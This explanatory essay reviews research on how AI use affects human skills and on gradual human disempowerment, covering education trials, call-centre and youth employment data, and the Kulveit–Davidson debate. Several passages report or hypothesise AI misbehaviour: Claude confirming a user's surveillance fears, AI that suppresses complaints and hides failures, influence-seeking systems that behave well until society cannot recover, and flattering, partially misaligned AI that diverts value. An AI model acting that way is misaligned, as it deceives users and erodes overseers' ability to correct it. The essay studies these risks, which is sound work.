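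Doctors who learn with AI from the beginning may be affected differently. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees taught with AI did better on quality measures when they later worked independently. That study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result.

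### Learning with AI help

Education researchers can run randomised trials more easily than hospitals can. Fan (2026) reviews these trials in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* and finds that AI reliably improves the work people do with it, but its effect on what they can do alone ranges from clearly harmful to clearly beneficial.

In one of these trials, Bastani and colleagues tested two versions of an AI tutor with about 1,000 high-school students. Students who practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Students whose version gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better in practice and did not do detectably worse on the exam.

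Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found harm after only 10 to 15 minutes of AI use. In their first experiment, people worked on 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then three more without AI. Those who had used GPT-5 solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% in the control group.

Part of that gap came from how the researchers excluded participants. They removed anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This took out about 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, whose weaker members could get correct answers from the AI, so the remaining control group was stronger. Liu and colleagues noticed the problem and ran a second experiment, with 667 people, that excluded participants based on a test taken before the AI was available. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points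 to six (71% for the AI group against 77% for the control group). It was still statistically significant, but the difference in how often people gave up was not.

In the second experiment, most people who had the AI said they used it mainly to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. People who asked for hints solved 76%. Because participants chose how to use the AI, these results don't show that asking for hints protects people. The 12% who had access to the AI but said they did not use it solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%, even though both groups had worked without AI. Most of that difference probably comes from the kind of person who turns down help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86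 for those who had not asked.

#### Gains in learning

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that students with access to AI during a study session scored higher on a later test without it, by 0.27 standard deviations according to Fan's summary of the trial. For comparison, among students without AI, a grade average one standard deviation higher was associated with a test score only about 0.22 standard deviations higher. A smaller gain remained a week later. Some students may have broken the rules on the first test, and this was more likely among those who had been given AI. Fan adds that the gains were concentrated among students who asked the AI to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access. This last comparison is again between people who chose how to use the AI.

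AI may also help most when the person does the task and the AI comments. Fan describes a 968-person trial by Kumar and colleagues in which participants practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. Their skill improved by 0.98 standard deviations. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used AI for a workplace problem answered follow-up questions without it. Earlier AI use did not appear to harm anyone's answers, and it modestly improved those of less-educated participants. But the questions were about the same problem and came immediately afterwards, so they did not test lasting skill.

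#### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments involve a single session, so they can show how the effect of one session fades but not how the effects of many sessions add up. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested 55 students twice after one session. Those with AI wrote better programs, scoring 0.89 against 0.69, but remembered less about them. Straight after the session, 48% of the students with AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85% of those without it. At the second test, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. These are much smaller losses than forgetting how to program.

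In another trial that Fan describes, Barcaui gave 120 students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied. Those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. Some of the loss can evidently last more than a month, but a single late test cannot show whether the gap had been shrinking.

The longest record, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), covers millions of interactions on an online mathematics platform over the 11 quarters after the release of ChatGPT. Students began to spend less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their scores fell on later supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones, which suggests that many were getting answers from AI. The knowledge-collapse model would predict the fall in study time. But 11 quarters of decline would not prove that harm builds up in each student.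 The platform's average would also keep falling if each student lost the same amount immediately on adopting AI, as long as more students kept adopting it.

### Signs of disempowerment in real conversations

Trials cover only people who agree to take part, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary use through 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Language models rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. The researchers call these effects situational disempowerment. The term refers to one person's situation rather than a society-wide loss of influence, and it includes the loss of a skill only if the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values.

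The most common kind of severe case, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's view of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations. For example, a user increasingly suspects they are under surveillance, and Claude repeatedly tells them the evidence is conclusive. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

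The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of regretted or inauthentic actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people rarely return to a conversation to say they regret what they did.

As with the agents' cheating rates, the average does not show how the cases are spread among users. If every user had 500 conversations a year, each with the same 0.076% chance of severe reality distortion, about 32% of users would have at least one such conversation, and hardly anyone would have many. If instead the chance were 38% for one user in 500 and zero for everyone else, the overall rate would be the same, but each affected user would have about 190 such conversations. Sharma and colleagues could not distinguish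 these two patterns because, to protect privacy, they did not link conversations from the same user.

Most of the conversation groups with potential for distorted beliefs showed escalation within a conversation, as the user brought new claims and Claude confirmed them. Where users handed over moral judgments or decisions, the level usually stayed the same. A language model wrote these descriptions, and there was no comparison group, so they cannot show whether Claude caused the escalation or went along with it.

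#### The trend over a year

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which they used because Anthropic keeps rated conversations for longer. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Signs of actual harm also increased in the summer but fell again towards the end of the period.

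The rise began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued over several months instead of jumping on release. A shift towards riskier subjects explains only part of it, because the rate also rose within those subjects. The people leaving feedback may also have changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer users send ratings to complain about them, so emotional conversations become a larger share of the rated conversations. People may also have become more willing to reveal that they were vulnerable. The trend comes from a changing collection of conversations, so it does not show that individual users were losing control over time.

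Users gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. They did so less often than usual when there were signs that they had acted against their own values, often with regret. But when they had adopted distorted beliefs, they still rated the conversations more favorably than usual. A developer who trained a model on these ratings alone would reward some of the patterns that worried the researchers.

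### Which shapes the evidence can tell apart

Suppose a trial finds a harm of 0.20 standard deviations after four weeks of use, about the size of the fall in social satisfaction with sycophantic AI. In the minimal model, that result is compatible with very different futures, depending on how much of the harm heals each week:

| Healing per week | Harm after 1 week | After 2 weeks | After 4 weeks | After a year of use | Four weeks after stopping at week 4 |
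|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.60 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

The first row assumes steady growth. A harm of 2.6 standard deviations would be enormous, so growth would almost certainly slow before reaching that size, but four weeks of data cannot show when. In the other two rows, the harm levels off at 0.34 and 0.21. With about 340 people in each group, as in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, each week's gap between the groups is uncertain by about ±0.15. The first two rows never differ by more than about 0.02 during the trial. Measuring the same people repeatedly makes the estimates more precise, but not nearly enough to tell these two rows apart.

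The trials can distinguish between more extreme patterns of change over time. In Kirk and colleagues' data, the appeal of warmer models faded with use, while the gaps in disclosure and reliance between emotional and political conversations widened over four weeks. People's view of the AI as a tool or a friend settled within the first week. In the sycophancy trial, the shift in where people would turn for advice also came early, which fits poorly with steady growth from zero. Ibrahim and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the effects they measured would intensify or level off over months or years.

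Researchers would learn much more by measuring people again after they stop. Four weeks after stopping, the predicted values for the three rows are 0.20, 0.08 and 0.01, and a study with about 220 people in each group could distinguish the first from the last by two standard errors. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial is the only one described here that followed the same people before, during and after extended use. It found no lasting change in either direction, but its margin of error was too wide to establish full recovery. The trials of chatbot companions and sycophancy did not follow participants after the use ended. Researchers extending those trials will also find it hard to get people to stop, because participants can use their own chatbots at home.

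Even a month of perfect data would miss some of what happens over years. A person who confides less in friends may still have the same friends after three weeks but fewer after three years. People can also adapt, as they did when they tired of the warmer models. The AI changes too, and the version of GPT-4o used in the sycophancy trial was already more than a year old when the trial ran in early 2026.

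To study skills, Fan proposes linking consenting people's usage records to regular tests they take without AI, while randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback. If the tests continued after randomly chosen participants lost access to the AI, researchers could measure how fast any loss of skill builds up and how fast people recover from it.

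## How people could lose influence to AI step by step

People could lose influence to AI without using it much themselves. If companies, governments and the media come to rely on AI instead of workers, officials and writers, those people lose a way of affecting what the institutions do. Gradual disempowerment is a lasting loss of this kind across the economy, culture and the state. It may begin with ordinary use of AI. Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone, even if the AI distorts the values the team acts on.

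### From Christiano's "whimper" to gradual disempowerment

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an early version of this scenario. He noted that trial and error works well for goals people can measure quickly but badly for other goals. A campaign can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but no quick test shows whether electing Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Machine learning can try far more strategies than people can, so he expected it to widen the gap between the two kinds of goals. A police force that used AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer might end up with a system that suppresses complaints and hides failures.

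For a while people would notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually that job would also become too complex, and they would hand it to AI systems that pursue measurable goals of their own. Christiano thought people might never all agree at any one moment that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for a while. He called this "going out with a whimper". The post also describes a "bang", in which AI systems that seek influence behave well until society could no longer recover if they failed together. He added that a society good at fixing small failures might never get a medium-sized warning.

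In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why such a change would be hard to reverse. Once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, AIs do almost everything in the world, and they do not want the change reversed.

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system seeks power. Institutions have served people partly because they needed human labour, consent and attention. An employer has to pay its workers enough to keep them, and a government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and officials cannot ignore all of them for long. People also have explicit controls, such as votes and consumer choice, but these have always worked alongside institutions' need for people. AI that does the same work better or more cheaply removes that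 need.

Competition then makes it hard to hold back from delegating to AI. A company that keeps its human staff may lose customers to one that replaces them with AI, and Christiano expected states that slowed down to fall behind economically and militarily. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the result as the accumulation of many local delegations, often rational ones. Each delegation corresponds to a load in the minimal model.

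Losses in one area can cause losses in the others. Companies that earn most of the income can pay for lobbying and media, which affects politics and culture. Voters who come to admire AI judgement may elect governments that delegate more to it, and those governments may loosen the rules on automation. Culture may be the hardest of the three to monitor. People can see that they have lost a job, but *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that they may never feel a cultural loss, because culture shapes the preferences they would use to judge it.

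### A state that lives on AI profits

One such loop runs through taxes:

AI replaces workers → wages and wage taxes shrink → the state depends more on AI companies → policy favours those companies → AI replaces more workers

To see how the money moves, suppose an economy taxes wages at 40% and profits at 20%, and automation raises output by 50% while halving wages.

| | Before automation | After automation |
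|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 150 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Profits | 40 | 120 |
| Tax on wages | 24 | 12 |
| Tax on profits | 8 | 24 |
| Total revenue | 32 | 36 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 75% | 33% |

Revenue rises by 12.5%, much less than output. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) finds the same pattern in a model of European Union countries, where automation shifts income towards more lightly taxed capital. If the cost of public services keeps pace with output, the government in the example needs 48 and has only 36. Raising the tax on profits to 30% would close the gap exactly. Whether people lose out therefore depends on their still being able to make the government raise the tax when two-thirds of its revenue comes from AI companies.

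By then, strikes would do less damage because AI would do most of the work, and if the government had also automated its offices and police, it would need fewer officials to cooperate. The companies, meanwhile, could threaten to move their profits abroad.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this to rentier states, which live mostly on income from resources such as oil. It gives Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong about both countries, which are fairly rich. They better illustrate a different danger, which is that citizens can live comfortably but cannot vote out their rulers. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so it may matter a great deal whether a country builds democratic institutions before it gains easy revenue.

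#### When recovery needs influence

In this loop, the damage stock is the influence over the state that people have lost. The recovery forces are elections, strikes, new taxes and public ownership. They differ from the bacteria that clean up oil, because people need influence to win influence back. A simple way to include this is

S(t+1) = S(t) + a − rS(t)(1 − S(t))

where S is the share of influence lost, a is the load per period and r sets the strength of recovery. The last term is small when people have lost little, because there is little to win back. It is also small when they have lost nearly everything, because they have little left to fight with. Recovery is fastest when half their influence is gone, and even then it can only offset a load of r/4.

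With r = 0.2, that limit is 0.05 per period. Under a load of 0.04, the loss levels off at about 28%. A load of 0.06 takes away half of people's influence in about 25 periods and all of it in about 52. The decline is slow in the middle, with the loss rising only from 39% to 61% between periods 15 and 35. Cutting the load back to 0.04 returns the loss to about 28% if the cut comes by period 42, when people have lost 71% of their influence. By period 43, they would need a deeper cut to recover.

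These numbers are invented, and Kulveit and colleagues give no such equation. Their argument covers some parts of the loop better than others:

| Part of the loop | In the tax example | What Kulveit and colleagues provide |
|---|---|---|
| Damage stock | Influence over the state that people have lost | A description, but no measure |
| Loads | Jobs automated and decisions delegated | The causes, but no rate |
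| Recovery | Elections, strikes, taxes and public ownership | Reasons why existing controls would weaken, but not by how much |
| Point of no return | People can no longer get the load cut | An argument that it could exist, but not where |

The research priorities in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) include finding that point and distinguishing AI that helps people do more from AI that displaces their influence. The paper adds that gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military systems alone.

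Any such framework must separate how much influence people have now from their chance of losing it permanently, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) does. In the equation above, people who have lost 90% of their influence recover if the load stops, but people who have lost only 75% do not recover if the load continues at 0.04.

### Counting who can decide

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the research institute RAND, contains the most developed formal measure so far. Moon and Boudreaux use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question by agreeing among themselves, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would lose that power when any member left. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed,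 how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human.

Take a committee of five that decides by majority. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, and there are ten ways to choose three from five. Now suppose AI systems replace the members one at a time:

| AI members | Coalitions of humans only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
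| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Suppose AI systems replace the members of a five-person committee one at a time, and any three votes decide. The first replacement changes one seat in five but removes six of the ten three-person groups through which humans could decide alone. After the third, the two remaining humans cannot decide anything without an AI, while the three AI systems can decide everything without a human. Counting human seats would show only a steady decline from five to zero, not these changes in who can decide alone.

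Moon and Boudreaux call the replacement of humans by AI members "AI enfranchisement". In "human disenfranchisement", people leave the decision without being replaced. If a committee shrinks from five people to three, the minimal coalition falls from three members to two, and the number of such coalitions falls from ten to three.

The third mechanism, agenda control, is harder to see because an auditor who counted only the final votes would find humans fully in control. Suppose an AI system picks three of ten possible sites for a hospital, and five people vote on those three. Any three voters can choose any site on the list, but even all five together cannot choose one of the other seven. A coalition would have to include the AI to be able to choose any of the ten sites.

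In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A human dictator would also meet that condition, so an auditor has to check who belongs to the coalition. People could lose all their power before the end state is reached. In the table's last row they have none, although ten minimal coalitions remain.

The measures suit courts, boards and parliaments, which have written rules for making decisions. They are harder to apply to a market or a culture, where nobody votes and influence comes in degrees. For everyday delegation, Boudreaux suggests simpler indicators in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026): how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" based on the model, which governments and companies could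 run when a new AI model is released.

An AI's override rate can fall because the AI makes fewer mistakes or because reviewers have stopped reading its work. If its error rate falls from 20% to 2%, a reviewer who catches every mistake will override it a tenth as often. An auditor could tell the two causes apart by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewer catches.

Such checks would have to continue after release. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a single user who increasingly relies on an AI adviser. A test at launch might correctly find that no single answer can do much harm, but that finding depends on how much the user still questions the answers, and the answers themselves change how much the user does so.

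### Work and ownership

Past automation destroyed many jobs and still left most people richer. The usual explanation is that machines took over some tasks and people moved to others that machines could not do. Whether this continues depends on whether such tasks run out. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, notes that the only chart in the paper by Kulveit and colleagues was inspired by one of several scenarios by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In that scenario, there is a limit to how complex useful tasks can be, AI eventually does all of them, and the human share of income collapses. In another, there is no limit, and people keep their share, at least at first.

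In *Artificial General Intelligence and the Social Contract*, Stiefenhofer (2025) proves that in his model AI capital can grow without limit, at the expense of wages and jobs, if the costs of AI rise more slowly than the amount of AI.

People could lose influence even if they became richer. A government that funded generous benefits with taxes on AI might raise its citizens' living standards and stop consulting them. Past gains in welfare are therefore weak evidence against gradual disempowerment, unless the way people gained them also preserved their bargaining power.

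Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, made the most detailed criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argues that people who lose their wages can keep their economic power because they will still own the machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If AI systems earn wages, competition among easily copied systems may keep those wages low, and governments could tax them at more than 50%. In the tax example, people would still receive all 150 units of output. Davidson expects a small group of people to receive most of it, which would concentrate power to an extreme degree but would not disempower everyone.

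Jan Kulveit replied that shares and taxes both depend on a state that enforces them. If people stop earning wages, they depend more on the state, which is under less pressure to serve them. He also thought it would be hard to own a fair part of the economy while technology was transforming it. Another commenter noted that, even with good advice, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in leading AI companies such as OpenAI.

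Davidson answered that property already depends entirely on the state, so nothing changes when income comes from shares. That is true legally, but the scenario weakens the practical reasons governments now have to protect ordinary people's savings, which come from needing those people to work and pay tax.

Wider ownership would help. Davidson suggests that the state give everyone money from AI taxes, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. Their income would then not depend on a new political decision every year. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) describes similar plans, including Julian Le Grand's "universal basic capital", which would give each citizen a stake in companies, and Giacomo Corneo's sovereign wealth fund, which would collect returns on capital and share them out. Voters could probably win such a fund more easily while employers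 still needed them. *Token Taxes* likewise argues for legislating early, before governments lose the incentive to do so.

Some owners might support sharing out of self-interest. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (2025) presents a model in which AI replaces skilled workers, reducing demand for mass-produced goods and hurting the companies that sell them. Owners who sell mostly to other companies would have less to fear from this fall in demand.

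### Voters, kings and backlash

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people could keep their votes while those votes come to matter less. In its scenario, officials see human deliberation as slow and delegate more of it to AI. People then get less practice and become worse at judging the AI's decisions. Eventually they cannot challenge those decisions, so they keep formal authority without deciding much themselves.

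Kulveit compares people who gradually lose influence to AI with the British monarch. Officials still collect taxes in the monarch's name. Monarchs once had a say in what those taxes were and could spend the money, but the king now has little control over either.

A commenter on Davidson's post objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. Later monarchs gave up their remaining power after seeing what had happened to others, including Louis XVI of France. By that analogy, people would notice an attempt to take their power and fight it, and the outcome would look more like the sudden takeover that Kulveit contrasts with his own scenario.

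The philosopher Petr Jedlička makes a similar objection in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticising both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for including only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies also reflect on what is happening to them. People who believe AI threatens their jobs may form coalitions, demand new laws or refuse to use it, and may do so before the harm arrives, just as depositors who expect a bank to fail can start a run on it. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of invention as opening a door that people can choose whether to walk through.

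If a backlash doubled the strength of recovery in the equation above to r = 0.4, people's loss of influence under a load of 0.06 would level off at 18% instead of becoming total. But Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause a major social rupture rather than a smooth correction. If he is right, the gradual scenario becomes less likely, though the alternative may not be any safer. A backlash also requires people to feel that they are losing something, and *Memetic Capture* questions whether they would in the case of culture.

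### Honest advisers and the need for misalignment

Davidson's central objection is that an honest AI could warn people. He asks how the heads of the American and Chinese governments and the leading AI companies could lose power if each had a truthful, superintelligent adviser. They are few enough to negotiate, and the same AI could help them reach a deal. He guesses that if developers solved alignment, the technical problem of making AI do what people intend, everyone losing power would be about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

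Kulveit answers that the outcome depends on whom the AI serves. If a government's AI serves the institution, its leaders may come to approve decisions they had no part in making. If it serves the president personally, the country moves from a republic towards a dictatorship, and both citizens and officials would resist. Davidson responds by asking why leaders would not foresee the first outcome and change the AI's goals. He also asks why an AI loyal to the state would fail to pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people.

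People may also not choose honest advisers. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people try different styles of AI, a small majority wanted to continue with the one that always agreed with them. Davidson includes this possibility in his attempt to make the strongest case for the scenario. His version has about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs. The AI systems do not seek power, but they are somewhat misaligned, and anyone who wants to compete has to use them. They return a little value to their owners and divert more than 99% to goals people do not share. Companies sell AI that flatters its users and plays down the danger, and people adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing.

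Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected, but he doubts that such partial misalignment would last. With millions of AI researchers working on alignment for years, reasonably cooperative AI systems would help make their successors more cooperative. If they sabotaged the work instead, the problem would be the familiar one of power-seeking AI.

Kulveit and Davidson disagree partly about what "aligned" means. Kulveit thinks the scenario still works if AI does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants in a way that is "not egregiously bad". He accepts that it would fail if alignment meant carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Davidson still disagreed after Kulveit explained this. Under Kulveit's lower standard, Davidson would worry far less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

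Davidson also suggests leaving much of the work until later, because people can study a gradual problem as it develops and use better AI to solve it. That is reasonable if someone is measuring the loss of influence. In the equation above, people have 42 periods in which to make a moderate cut. But they would have to know that their influence was shrinking, and for 20 of those periods it shrinks by only about one percentage point per period.

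### What the labour figures show

Call centres are a good place to look for early effects, because chatbots can already do some of the work. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts global call centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount at the end of the quarter was lower than a year earlier in each of the eight most recent quarters, but in no other quarter since 2009, and the latest fall was the steepest.

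In middle-income countries, call centre employment tracked other office jobs until the release of ChatGPT, then stalled or fell while the other jobs kept growing. The timing fits AI as a cause, and the growth in other office jobs makes a general slump an unlikely explanation, but this does not rule out other changes specific to call centres. The decline is also slow so far. At its average pace, employment would take more than thirty years to halve, though it would take less time if the decline sped up.

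Among the workers in middle-income countries who move to other jobs, only 10.8% go into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where their median pay rises by 7% to 13%. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. These workers have lost some bargaining power in the labour market, but the figures don't measure whether they have lost any influence over their employers or governments.

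AI can also increase demand for such workers. Economists told Fortune (May 2026) that AI may make it easier to trade labour across borders by reducing language barriers. They pointed to earlier research in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. Jobs may therefore grow in one country while they disappear in another, and a global total would not show either change.

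Younger workers in the United States show a sharper change. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly payroll records up to September 2025. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other occupations, after accounting for company-wide shocks, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The falls were concentrated where AI automates work instead of helping people do it, and remained when the researchers left out technology companies.

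A drop in entry-level recruitment can take decades to show in the size of an occupation's workforce. If careers last 40 years and recruitment falls by 16% and stays there, the workforce shrinks by only 0.4% of its original size each year. By the time experienced people are scarce, few may remain who could do the work without AI or train others to do it. Moon and Boudreaux recommend testing for this by asking whether an organisation could still restore human decision-making if it had to.

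The unemployment rate could also fail to reflect the change. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that AI's effect on the American labour market may be showing up as slower hiring. When a company doesn't advertise a post, it dismisses nobody, so people have no event to protest about.

All of these figures measure the first step of the tax loop, in which AI replaces workers. Evidence for the later steps would include a fall in the share of public revenue that comes from taxes on wages, followed by policies that favoured AI companies over voters who opposed them. Even the fall in wage taxes could have other causes, such as an ageing population.

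### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies publicly argued about how much power people should give up to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some people at Anthropic believe sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decision-making. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a "handover" of society and a loss of "agency and control", according to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

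Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, notes that Amodei was separating the question of whether AI should govern people from that of whether it should do more of their work, analysis and decision-making.

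The dispute shows that some people who build AI take a deliberate handover seriously, and that three prominent leaders publicly oppose one. It is weak evidence for or against gradual disempowerment. Sincere public statements may not change what a company does under competition, and gradual disempowerment doesn't require anyone to favour a handover. People could reject AI government at every election and still lose influence through the work they delegate to AI between elections.

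Davidson would question whether the delegation itself is bad. He argues that people are selfish and often incompetent, that well-aligned AI might serve their interests better than they do, and that refusing to hand it control could be a grave mistake. Kulveit's concern about whom the AI serves applies here too. It also matters whether people could take a decision back if they disliked the results.

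The Straits Times reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was already writing more than 90% of the company's code and speeding up work on the next model. Amodei has warned that AI's ability to improve itself may need limits. The 90% figure measures how much code-writing people have delegated, but not who decides what to build, how carefully engineers read the code, or how often they reject it. An agency audit would have to measure those things.

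## How many small disruptions could end in collapse

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposed the accumulative hypothesis, in which earlier harms leave society too weak to survive a final disaster. Gradual disempowerment does not require such a disaster, because people could lose their influence while everything kept running.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh uses the term "decisive hypothesis" for the view that an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a decline beyond recovery, comes from one abrupt, large-scale event. Toby Ord's definition fits this view because it excludes "any combination of events that is bad in sum". The standard example is a superintelligent AI whose goal is to make paperclips. It seizes the world's resources and eliminates anyone who might switch it off.

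Under the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems, none of which has to be superintelligent, cause smaller disruptions that weaken society. These include disinformation, surveillance and job losses, which people usually class as ethical or social problems. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that such concerns were not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh thinks it is a mistake to separate social harms from existential ones, because some social harms could be early stages of an existential one.

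She compares the two routes using systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance starts in one place, such as a mistaken trade on a stock market, and spreads when other trading programs react automatically. It grows as systems build on one another's errors, or as its effects return to where they started and cause more trouble, until the whole system shifts abruptly.

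In the decisive case, one AI affects almost everything at once, and each resource it gains makes it harder to stop. In the accumulative case, each AI system disturbs only part of society, but the disturbances reinforce one another. For example, a government might increase surveillance, citizens might resist, and the government might respond by watching them more closely. As these effects build up, society becomes less able to correct itself.

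### The 2040 scenario

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

By then even mirrors and refrigerators are online, and criminals have built networks of hacked devices that can attack power grids. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. People censor themselves because they assume someone is watching.

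An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, crash. People riot, and years of false stories make it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail too. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

Kasirzadeh writes that a modest disturbance could cause collapse once society is fragile, but the scenario involves simultaneous blackouts on three continents, which would be a disaster even for a healthy society. It therefore doesn't show how much the earlier harms contribute. Insecure devices clearly help make the attack possible, and distrust clearly hampers the response. Surveillance and the loss of rights also appear among the causes, but Kasirzadeh doesn't explain how they contribute to the final sequence of events.

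### A shrinking margin of safety

A model could make the hypothesis more precise by having accumulated damage reduce the largest shock that society can survive, as wear does in some mixed shock models. Kasirzadeh gives no numerical model, so the numbers here are invented.

Suppose an undamaged society can survive any shock up to 100, and each unit of damage S lowers that limit by one. If the largest shock of each year follows an exponential distribution with mean 10, the chance of collapse in a year is

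p = e^(−(100 − S)/10)

Every ten units of damage multiply this chance by about 2.7, although the shocks themselves never get worse.

| Damage | Largest survivable shock | Yearly chance of collapse | Yearly chance with heavy-tailed shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 30 | 70 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 12,900 |
| 50 | 50 | 1 in 150 | 1 in 7,800 |
| 70 | 30 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 3,600 |

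If damage starts at zero and grows by one unit a year, society has about a 7% chance of collapsing within 50 years and a 41% chance within 70. Without the damage, the chance over 70 years would be 0.3%. Once damage reaches 70, a shock just above 30 is enough to cause collapse. Shocks that large occur about once every twenty years, so society would probably have survived several of them by then.

The last column uses a different distribution of shocks, in which the chance of a shock larger than x is proportional to x^(−1.5). An undamaged society faces the same yearly risk as in the exponential case, but seventy units of damage multiply that risk by six instead of 1,100. If the main danger comes from rare, enormous shocks, society's condition beforehand matters much less, and preventing the shocks matters more. The accumulative hypothesis is therefore most persuasive for crises that a healthy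 society would survive.

### When harms add up to more than their sum

A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Adam Bales (2025) applies the idea to AI in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. In the scenario he explores, AI causes several kinds of harm, these harms together do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and the result is an existential catastrophe. He argues only that this scenario is plausible enough to investigate.

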